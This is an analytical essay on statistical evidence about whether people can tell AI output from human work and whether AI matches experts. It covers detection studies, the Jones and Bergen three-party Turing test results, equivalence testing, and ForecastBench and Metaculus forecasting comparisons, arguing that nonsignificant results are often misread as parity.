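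The count of 17 against six relies on the studies' own conclusions, but small samples affect those too. Wachholz, Manno and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, showed six coaches two half-marathon training plans and asked which one came from ChatGPT. Four answered correctly. The abstract says that even professional coaches are "often unable to distinguish" such plans, and the study is one of the 17. Coaches who were guessing would do at least as well 34% of the time, so the result does not show that they could tell the plans apart. But only a perfect score would have been significant, and coaches who were each right 80% of the time would achieve that in only 26% of such studies.

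Some researchers report that their studies lacked power. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, which is not in the review, had eight people rate the quality of ten statements and found no significant difference between AI and human writing. Its estimated power to detect a medium-sized difference was 14.1%.

Only four of the 17 studies had 20 raters or fewer, so small size is not the whole explanation. Researchers were also answering different questions. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did significantly better than chance on both real and cloned voices. They called people "poorly equipped" because missing about 40% of clones leaves them open to fraud. That judgment is reasonable, but it put their study among the 17 with no confidence that people beat chance.

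Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that under certain conditions listeners cannot accurately tell AI voices from real ones, but their study is among the six on the other side. Listeners could distinguish generic synthetic voices from human ones, but could barely tell clones of particular people from human voices. On a sensitivity scale where zero means no ability to discriminate, 50 listeners averaged 0.10 for clones in one experiment (p = 0.100) and another 50 averaged 0.13 in the next (p = 0.018). These results are practically the same, but a tally of significant results would count the first as a failure and the second as a success.

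Readers whose accuracy is consistently below 50% have noticed a difference but misread it. In the poetry study, accuracy was below chance, and readers were more likely to call a poem human if it was by AI than if it was by a well-known poet. If that pattern is real, the poems were distinguishable, contrary to the paper's title, but readers were wrong about which kind was which.

### Accuracy on text is often close to 50%

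None of these problems means that people are good at recognizing AI text. The results that Ramos lists include 53.2% for 151 consumers judging restaurant reviews, 49.9% for 60 trainee teachers judging school essays and 54% for 20 surgeons judging full-length manuscripts. Better intervals would not change these figures. All three voice studies had intervals above 50%, compared with two of the 24 text results.

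*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative null result. In the study, 82 medical students and 46 physicians saw the same 48 exam questions, half written by GPT-4o and half by people, and identified the source 49% of the time. The team used the questions as its unit of analysis, and the spread between them gives an interval of about 45% to 52%. This suggests that people have at most a very slight average ability to identify the source of questions of this kind. Using the 128 participants as the sample size would widen the interval to 40% to 58%, so counting raters can also make good evidence of near-chance performance look weaker than it is. The result applies to short, formulaic texts that experts had checked and sometimes edited.

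An underpowered study can also be informative if one looks at the interval and not just the p-value. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, planned for more than 95 mental health clinicians but had to stop at 43 for lack of time and money. The clinicians judged 208 answers to newspaper readers' questions and were right 45% of the time (p = 0.27). The answers came in pairs, one by GPT-4 and one by an expert, so a mistake about one probably often meant a mistake about the other. Counting each pair as a single judgment gives an interval of 36% to 55%, which makes high accuracy unlikely. But the interval doesn't account for clinicians judging several pairs, and all the answers concerned the same six questions.

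Accuracy also depends on who is judging and what they know. In one experiment in the review, 21 women talked with virtual characters. Their accuracy was 85% when they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% when they did not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people averaged 50% to 52% accuracy on AI-written self-descriptions, and training that raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. It also reports that people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy and pointed to specific cues in the text.

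## The Turing test: passing by a result that is not significant

In a Turing test, people try to tell whether they are talking with a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick the person.

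Jones and Bergen (2026) report that three AI systems passed the Turing test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the three, as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual person. But Jones and Bergen also count a system as passing when interrogators are not significantly better than chance at identifying the person. This result can mean that people can't tell the machine from a person, or that the study had too few games to show that they can.

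### The games and their results

The first two experiments, which Jones and Bergen released as a preprint in March 2025, involved 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight games of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human the interrogator had to identify. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The systems were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two prompts. One gave little more than the goal and some background, and the other described the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

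The version published in May 2026 added an experiment with 15-minute games, in which 205 other online workers played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place.

| System | Interrogators | Games in which they chose it as the human | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | online workers | 111 of 147 (76%) | 68% to 82% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | students | 74 of 107 (69%) | 60% to 77% |
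| Llama, persona | online workers | 90 of 139 (65%) | 57% to 72% |
| Llama, persona | students | 49 of 108 (45%) | 36% to 55% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | online workers | 32 of 76 (42%) | 32% to 53% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | students | 18 of 65 (28%) | 18% to 40% |
| Llama, no persona | online workers | 33 of 70 (47%) | 36% to 59% |
| Llama, no persona | students | 14 of 53 (26%) | 16% to 40% |
| ELIZA | online workers | 20 of 73 (27%) | 18% to 39% |
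| ELIZA | students | 11 of 60 (18%) | 11% to 30% |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | online workers | 89 of 150 (59%) | 51% to 67% |
| Llama, persona, 15 minutes | online workers | 84 of 151 (56%) | 48% to 63% |
| ELIZA, 15 minutes | online workers | 16 of 95 (17%) | 11% to 26% |

The intervals treat games as independent, which is more reasonable here than in most detection studies. In the five-minute experiments, each interrogator met each combination of system and prompt at most once, so no interrogator contributes more than one game to the same row. But each person also played the human in four games, and an unconvincing person may have lost several of them to the same system.

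With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, with 111 wins in 147 games in one set and 74 in 107 in the other. If interrogators had guessed at random, the chance of it winning at least that many would have been less than one in a billion for the first set and less than one in 10,000 for the second. Correcting for multiple tests would not change this result.

GPT-4.5's result also satisfies a stricter definition of passing. In *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) says that a machine passes a three-party test if interrogators have a true probability of at least 50% of choosing it as the human. The observed share is only evidence about that probability. Giunti says that GPT-4.5's results, if confirmed, are the first experimental demonstration that a machine has passed in this sense.

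In a two-party test, where the interrogator talks with one partner and decides whether it is human, the machine must be judged human as often as real people are, so 50% is the wrong reference. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier experiment by the same group, found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but real people more often. GPT-4 therefore fell short of Giunti's criterion, despite the paper's title.

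### Llama's 56% is an average of 45% and 65%

Llama with the persona prompt won 139 of its 247 five-minute games, or 56%, but its win rate differed between the two groups of interrogators. Online workers chose Llama as the human 65% of the time and students 45%, a difference of 19 points with a 95% interval from 7 to 32. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of interrogators, and would have been about 52% if students had played twice as many games as online workers.

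UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says that Llama's 56% made it "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". This is wrong for the online workers, who chose Llama significantly more often than the person. Among students the difference was not significant, but the interval runs down to 36%, so students may have been able to recognize Llama as often as 64% of the time. Even the combined 56% is borderline significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the method. In The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) simply counted two models as having passed.

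The paper gives two different test statistics for Llama's result among students, z = −0.96 and z = −0.19, although both compare results from the same games with 50%. The published counts imply −0.96.

### Indistinguishable from a person and from ELIZA

The result for GPT-4.5 without a persona shows most clearly why a null result is not evidence of equality. Online workers chose it as the human in 32 of 76 games. Because this was not significantly below half (p = 0.09), Jones and Bergen describe its win rate as "indistinguishable from humans" in that group. They also found no significant difference between the model and ELIZA. If a nonsignificant difference meant equality, GPT-4.5 would be equal to both a person and ELIZA, but the same workers could clearly tell ELIZA from a person.

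Students easily recognized GPT-4.5 without a persona, choosing it as the human in only 18 of 65 games. But the 14-point gap between students and online workers has a p-value of 0.07, so by the same standard the two groups were indistinguishable, and the results don't establish that students could detect the model while online workers could not.

The verdict for online workers also depends on the correction for multiple tests. The usual Bonferroni correction makes significance harder to reach, which makes it easier for a machine to pass by a nonsignificant result. In the 15-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen sensibly did the opposite and halved the p-values for this test. Their p-values for the persona prompt in the five-minute games are consistent with the same halving, but those for the models without a persona are not. If the value for GPT-4.5 among online workers had also been halved,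 it would have been about 0.04, and the model would have failed. Llama with the persona also came close to failing among students. It won 49 games, and with 47 its halved p-value would have been below 0.05.

### What ELIZA's failure shows

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result, and that a machine could win half its games because interrogators guessed. They included ELIZA to check for this. It won only 23% of its five-minute games, so they conclude that the interrogators and the design were sensitive enough to detect differences between humans and machines "in principle".

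This is a good answer to the worry that everyone was guessing. But ELIZA's win rate was 27 points below 50%, and a test that detects such a large difference can easily miss a smaller one. The next table shows how likely a machine is to fail a one-sided test at the 5% level, depending on how often interrogators can really recognize it. The column for 76 games corresponds to GPT-4.5 without a persona among online workers, and the column for 108 games to Llama with a persona among students.

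| Interrogators' true accuracy | 10 games | 76 games | 108 games | 300 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2% | 20% | 21% | 52% |
| 60% | 5% | 51% | 60% | 97% |
| 65% | 9% | 83% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 15% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 77% (as for ELIZA) | 29% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A machine that interrogators recognize 60% of the time has about an even chance of passing a 76-game test. ELIZA's failure is not evidence that the test can detect such a machine.

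Careless interrogators make small differences even harder to detect. If attentive interrogators always recognized ELIZA and the others guessed, guesses would account for about 47% of ELIZA's games. With that share of guesses, if the attentive interrogators recognized another model 65% of the time, overall accuracy against it would be only 58%. The 47% estimate is probably too high, since some participants had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human, such as that it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because it pulls results toward 50% but not past it.

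### Shorter tests are easier to pass

If a machine passes whenever interrogators do not perform significantly better than chance, the easiest way to pass is to play few games. Even ELIZA would pass a ten-game test 71% of the time.

Restrepo Echavarría tested ChatGPT-4 in ten games and reported in 2025 that interrogators had recognized it in nine. He concluded that he could safely reject the hypothesis that it passes. Giunti recalculated the two-sided p-value as 0.021, significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. If every nonsignificant result counted as a pass, a researcher who had chosen the 1% level would have had to declare that ChatGPT-4 passed, even though interrogators recognized it in nine games out of ten. Giunti avoids this mistake, explaining that failing to reject an interrogator accuracy of 50% does not confirm it. At the 1% level, the ten games are compatible with any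 true accuracy from 49% to 99%.

In a 2014 contest in London, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced judges that it was human in 10 of 30 conversations. Tested against 50%, that result has a one-sided p-value of 0.049 and a two-sided p-value of 0.099. If passing means not differing significantly from 50% at the 0.05 level, Goostman would narrowly fail a one-sided test and pass a two-sided one.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a more recent example, a Turing test in Finnish. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected judges to beat chance. The judges did not, so the model met the team's preregistered criterion for passing. The result is almost exactly even, but judges would have needed to get 22 of the 33 decided games right for a significant result. If their true accuracy were 60%, they would have reached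 22 only 28% of the time.

### How to show that a difference is small

Researchers often read a nonsignificant result as proof that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a nonsignificant finding made this mistake. No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin. Any claim that AI has reached parity with people, such as in forecasting, needs such a test.

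Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. The researcher begins by choosing a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. For a three-party Turing test with a margin of ten points, win rates between 40% and 60% would count as practically equal to 50%. The next step is to test two hypotheses about the true win rate p, each at the 5% level:

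p ≤ 0.5 − δ and p ≥ 0.5 + δ.

If the data reject both hypotheses, that the true win rate is above the margin and that it is below, we can conclude that it lies within the margin. An ordinary significance test assumes equality unless the data disprove it. Here the data must instead disprove a difference that matters, so a study can't establish equality merely by being small.

Llama won 49 of 108 games against students, or 45%. That rate is far enough below 60% to reject the upper hypothesis (p = 0.001) but not far enough above 40% to reject the lower one (p = 0.13). The data therefore do not show that Llama was within ten points of a person. They also don't show a difference from 50%, so the result is inconclusive.

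The same test can be done with a confidence interval. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026) that two one-sided tests at the 5% level succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

The number of games needed follows from Lakens's power formula. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, then for 80% power

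n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / δ²,

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level, 1.282 from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single game with even odds. A margin of five points requires about 860 independent games and a margin of ten points about 215. Halving the margin quadruples the number of games.

All the null results in the Turing test experiments come from fewer games than that. With 76 games, a machine that truly won half the time would have only about an 8% chance of being shown equal to a person within ten percentage points. Showing equality within five points would take at least about 270 games, because with fewer the 90% interval would be wider than the permitted range.

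### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing a margin because the choice depends on how people will use the result. They recommend stating and justifying the margin so that others can object. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This would correspond to a margin of 20 points, which is much too wide to count as equality.

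*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an evaluation of what language models can report about their own processing, gives the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. Researchers can do the same for the Turing test results that were not significantly different from 50%.

| System | Interrogators | 90% interval | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, persona | students | 38% to 53% | 12 points |
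| Llama, no persona | online workers | 38% to 57% | 12 points |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | online workers | 33% to 52% | 17 points |
| Llama, persona, 15 minutes | online workers | 49% to 62% | 12 points |

All four results fail a ten-point test of equality, but the 15-minute result fails only because Llama may have won too often. To pass in Giunti's sense, a machine only has to do no worse than a person. Lakens notes that researchers can test one side alone when only one direction matters. Here that would mean rejecting win rates below 50% minus the margin, which takes fewer games, about 620 for a margin of five points and 155 for ten. By that standard, the 15-minute games are good evidence that Llama passes, since they make it unlikely that online workers could recognize it more than about 51% of the time. The other three results fail even with a ten-point margin.

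*BEAGLE* (2026) reports an actual equivalence test of a system that imitates how students learn. In 852 judgments, 71 people distinguished the system's work from that of real students with 52.8% accuracy (p = 0.053). One more correct judgment would have made this result significant, so a report based on significance alone could have reached the opposite conclusion. The equivalence test depends less on a single judgment. It used a margin of 0.3 on a sensitivity scale, which corresponds to about 56% accuracy for an unbiased judge, and found that the difference was smaller than this margin (p = 0.038). But each person made about 12 judgments, and a correlation of only about 0.015 between judgments by the same person would make the equivalence result nonsignificant.

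### Winning too often

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt would fail any reasonable equivalence test, because interrogators chose it as the human far more often than they chose the actual person. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is about whether people can distinguish a machine from a human, not whether they misidentify it. On this reading, a 73% win rate is a problem because it shows that people noticed a difference, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it, as readers did with the poems they consistently misattributed.

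Jones and Bergen discuss this objection and argue that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed, one might win most of the time. They suggest that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. In their view, the test measures how well a participant matches the interrogator's idea of a human.

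This seems a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but not of the word "indistinguishable". An interrogator who learned the pattern and always chose the less convincing partner would be right about 73% of the time. The participants received no feedback after each game, so they could not learn the pattern. The experiment shows only that untrained people could not use the difference to find the human.

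### Longer games

Jones and Bergen conclude from the 15-minute experiment that their findings hold in longer conversations. The interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still failed to beat chance against either GPT-5 or Llama. GPT-5's advantage over people was only marginally significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.05. Its 59% win rate can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers, because both the model and the length of the games differed.

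Llama played in both experiments with the same persona prompt. Among online workers, its win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2, so the extra time may have made little difference or helped interrogators a lot. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators were more accurate against Llama in games that lasted longer (p = 0.01), which gives some reason to suspect that time helps.

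### No interrogator played enough games

Some people may be reliable judges even though the average interrogator is not, but the experiments could not identify them. Each interrogator played only four five-minute games, or two in the longer experiment, and even a perfect score on four two-option judgments would not be significant. The four games were also against different systems, so a perfect score would partly reflect an easy opponent such as ELIZA.

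Jones and Bergen nevertheless suggest that accuracy is "relatively homogeneous among the population", because neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted it. This is another null result, and people can differ greatly in a skill that none of these questions captures. Scores based on four games are also too noisy to reveal much. The one comparison with a clear result suggests that accuracy does vary, since students were more accurate than online workers against every system. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because students had more in common with each other and could ask about campus life or the latest slang.

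They also propose recruiting experts and letting people practise with feedback, to see whether anyone can reliably tell the difference. Testing individuals would require each person to play many more games against the same model. If an interrogator is right 75% of the time, fifty games would almost always be enough to show that they beat chance. At five minutes each, those games would take a little over four hours.

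## Forecasting: parity with superforecasters and 527 forecasters tested at once

Forecasting research has a stronger human baseline than the Turing test experiments, whose interrogators had no record of being good judges. It uses superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments where participants estimate the probability of events such as elections, conflicts and price changes. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Five weeks later, an independent analysis tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices and found none significantly better after correction for multiple testing. Both conclusions rest on differences that were not significant, and the tests could easily have missed real ones.

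### The questions, the score and the human reference

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions about the future, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Half of the standard questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records. One is whether expected inflation will be higher in a year than it is now.

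Forecasters answer with a probability f. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is

(f − o)².

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average 0.065. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The human data come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each received 20 at random and could answer more. About halfway through, they began to see and discuss each other's forecasts. Every question got at least three forecasts, and eight on average. Karger and colleagues took the median forecast on each question, and these medians scored 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p < 0.001).

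### Matching superforecasters and matching a superforecaster

A group's median forecast usually scores better than its typical member does. Suppose five people assign probabilities of 95%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens. Their individual Brier scores average 0.157, but the median forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. On any one question some members beat the median, as two do here, but few do so over many questions, because different people are far off each time.

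For the group's mean forecast, the advantage is a mathematical certainty:

average score of the members = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

The variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the members' average score. Its advantage grows as the members disagree more. The median has no such guarantee but usually behaves similarly. One brilliant forecaster can't move the median far, so it differs from a score that credits a group if any member succeeds.

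An AI system that matched the superforecasters' median would therefore probably be better than a typical superforecaster. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) called it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd, and suggested comparing one model with one person or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The objection applies less to the leading system in July 2026, from the company Cassi AI, because it combines forecasts from several models. ForecastBench is also poorly suited to comparing AI systems with individuals, because the organizers assigned each superforecaster only 20 questions.

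### What p-values of 0.41, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14 establish

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The null hypothesis is that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The one-sided p-values are 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

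Superforecasters ranked first in the table that the institute posted with the claim, so each p-value is the probability that a system would trail them by at least as much as it did if it were equally accurate. None of the p-values is low enough to show that superforecasters are better. That doesn't establish that the systems are equally good, which would require an equivalence test with a stated margin.

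A p-value of 0.14 means that the observed deficit was about 1.1 times its standard error. A true deficit twice as large as the observed one would fit the data as well as no deficit, and one 2.5 times as large would be just inside the usual one-sided 95% limit. Cassi's result is much closer to even. The four results also aren't independent, because they share a human reference. If the superforecasters were unlucky on their questions in 2024, all four systems look better than they should.

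The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance. It is cautious about claiming that AI is better than superforecasters, but the p-values are just as compatible with AI being worse.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

In 2024, the superforecasters and the models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard question worsened both groups' scores. That made a lead of 0.026 highly statistically significant. The 2026 systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was.

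For dataset questions, it models every score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Models that took part in several rounds link those rounds. If an old model trailed the superforecasters by 0.05 on the 2024 questions, and a new model later beat the old one by 0.04 on other questions, the estimated human lead over the new model is 0.01. This works only if the old model is as good on the later questions as on the earlier ones. If its knowledge is out of date, the later questions look harder than they are and the new model gets too much credit. The institute reduces this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But then no single model can connect 2024 with 2026, so the comparison needs a chain of models, and each link adds error. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who wrote the 2025 update, acknowledged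 that confidence in the rankings falls as fewer questions overlap. GPT-4.5, the best model at that time, had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

The institute doesn't need this chain for market questions, because it uses the market's Brier score to measure difficulty. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's, so a negative value means that the forecaster beat the market. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. On those, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173.

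They also had 521 resolved dataset forecasts. These came from only about 110 questions, each asked for up to eight dates, so they contain less independent information than 521 separate questions would. The overall score gives market questions and dataset forecasts equal weight, so half of the human reference depends on 57 market questions, each counting about as much as nine dataset forecasts.

The institute reported that Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, a lead of 0.0047. This lead is almost no evidence of a difference in ability, because the two published intervals imply a 95% interval for the difference in scores that runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'. To detect a lead this small 80% of the time, each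 side would need roughly 3,000 resolved market questions.

### Testing 527 forecasters against the market

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any ForecastBench entry beats the market. The 527 forecasters are entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Nearly all are AI systems, often variants of each other, and the superforecasters' median counts as one entry. For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times and checked how often the average adjusted score fell on the opposite side of zero from the observed average.

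After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) had 95% intervals entirely on the better side of the market.

If all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, a one-sided test at the 5% level would declare about 26 of them better by luck. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by requiring a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Dominus used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/527. The smallest p-value was 0.004, but the threshold was below 0.0001. The second was 0.017, against a threshold below 0.0002, and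 no later rank qualified either.

The figure of 26 overstates the problem because most entries are much worse than the market and would almost never beat it by luck. Dominus estimates that only about 90 could plausibly be as good as the market. By chance, about two of those would have an interval entirely on the better side of the market, which matches the number observed.

No entry beat the market significantly after a Bonferroni correction, because the lowest p-value, 0.004, is about 40 times the threshold. Dominus says that 2,000 resamples can't be used to assess Bonferroni, since they can't produce a p-value between zero and 0.0005, but this is true only for the entries that lost badly to the market.

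### What strictness costs

The next table assumes that the superforecasters' true advantage over the market equals the observed 0.0173, and that their scores vary between questions as much as the published interval implies.

| Number of tests corrected for | p-value needed | Chance of detecting the advantage with 57 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 64% | about 90 |
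| 2 | 0.025 | 52% | about 110 |
| 527 | 0.0001 | 4% | about 300 |

With a Bonferroni correction for 527 tests, superforecasters who really had this advantage would miss the significance threshold 96% of the time. Even if all 90 of their market questions had resolved, they would miss it almost 90% of the time. "None beat the market" is therefore a fair description of what this data can prove, but it is very weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or Cassi's system can beat the market.

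How many tests to correct for depends on why a result was singled out. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters are worth reporting because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference since 2024. One planned test with p = 0.017 is reasonable evidence that they beat the market on these questions. The argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the rankings. It had therefore already been picked from hundreds of entries, using many of the same forecasts that Dominus tested.

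The results also depend on which tests the correction groups together. Dominus corrected separately for entries that beat the market and entries that lost to it. If the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had covered two-sided p-values for both directions at once, the hundreds of entries that clearly lost would have raised the significance threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have counted as better than the market. Separating the directions was safer, because a 5% share of false positives among some 440 significant results allows about 22 false positives, which could easily include these two.

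### Which market price

Dominus tested something slightly different from the analysis's headline claim that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown. ForecastBench supplies a price from ten days before the forecast is due but scores entries against the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so anyone who simply submitted the supplied price would have scored about 0.008 worse than the newer price. Some of the 442 may therefore have lost to the newer price without losing to the one they were given, and Cassi and the superforecasters probably beat the supplied price by more than their adjusted scores suggest.

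The supplied price also makes it harder to interpret similar scores as similar skill, because forecasters who start from the same good forecast will get similar scores even if they differ greatly in what they could do alone. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were exact copies. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Dominus found that the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw the price too, and at least one explicitly agreed with it.

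### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the parity claim in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). The company objected that the institute compares constantly improving AI with a single human exercise from two years earlier, in which superforecasters worked "largely alone" and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the age of the data is documented.

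The complaint that participants worked alone is only partly right, since they could see and discuss each other's forecasts in the second half of the exercise. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) raises a stronger objection, that about eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic paid project uses 16 or more and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 median is therefore a real human baseline, but not the best that superforecasters can do.

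The institute does not appear to have published a separate reply. In its July post, it had already conceded that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and had announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July post and the Metaculus Cup tournament for the stronger claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance. Although he works with an AI forecasting company, de Neufville (2026) is more careful in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, where he takes "parity" to mean only that the difference is not statistically significant.

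An old baseline could bias the comparison in either direction. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, for instance by using AI themselves, in which case the old data understate their current accuracy. But if AI traders have made market prices more accurate over the same period, the market is harder to beat in 2026 than it was in 2024, and the adjusted scores understate the newer systems. Only a new round in which people and AI answer the same questions can show which effect is larger.

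Age also affects the published human score. The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted score plus a constant representing the average difficulty of all the questions. Dominus found that this constant rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder market questions entered the pool. As a result, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

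The constant also affects relative comparisons. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the index that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the constant from August, the same difference in adjusted scores would make the AI's error 33% larger.

Good Judgment's own evidence is no stronger. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which AI merely matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, but the period included only about a dozen of them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races, assuming the Democrat wins in Alaska. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democratic winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The races,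 all held on one day, are also not independent, because a national swing moves many of them in the same direction.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems. In each of six tournaments since 2024, it has asked new questions of both AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In recent seasons, a team of ten professionals has competed with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. This keeps luck in the selection from inflating the bots' result, a precaution missing from the claims about Cassi's lead.

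On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value |
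|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 | 0.935 |

In the first three seasons, the professionals' lead over the bots was significant, then not significant, then significant again. Finding out whether the bots' ability changed requires testing the change in their score between seasons, and neither change was significant. Their score improved by 2.4 points between the first two seasons, and a change at least that large would occur by luck about three quarters of the time. It then dropped by 8.8 points in the third season (p = 0.24). The data therefore don't support the claim that the bots caught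 up and then fell behind.

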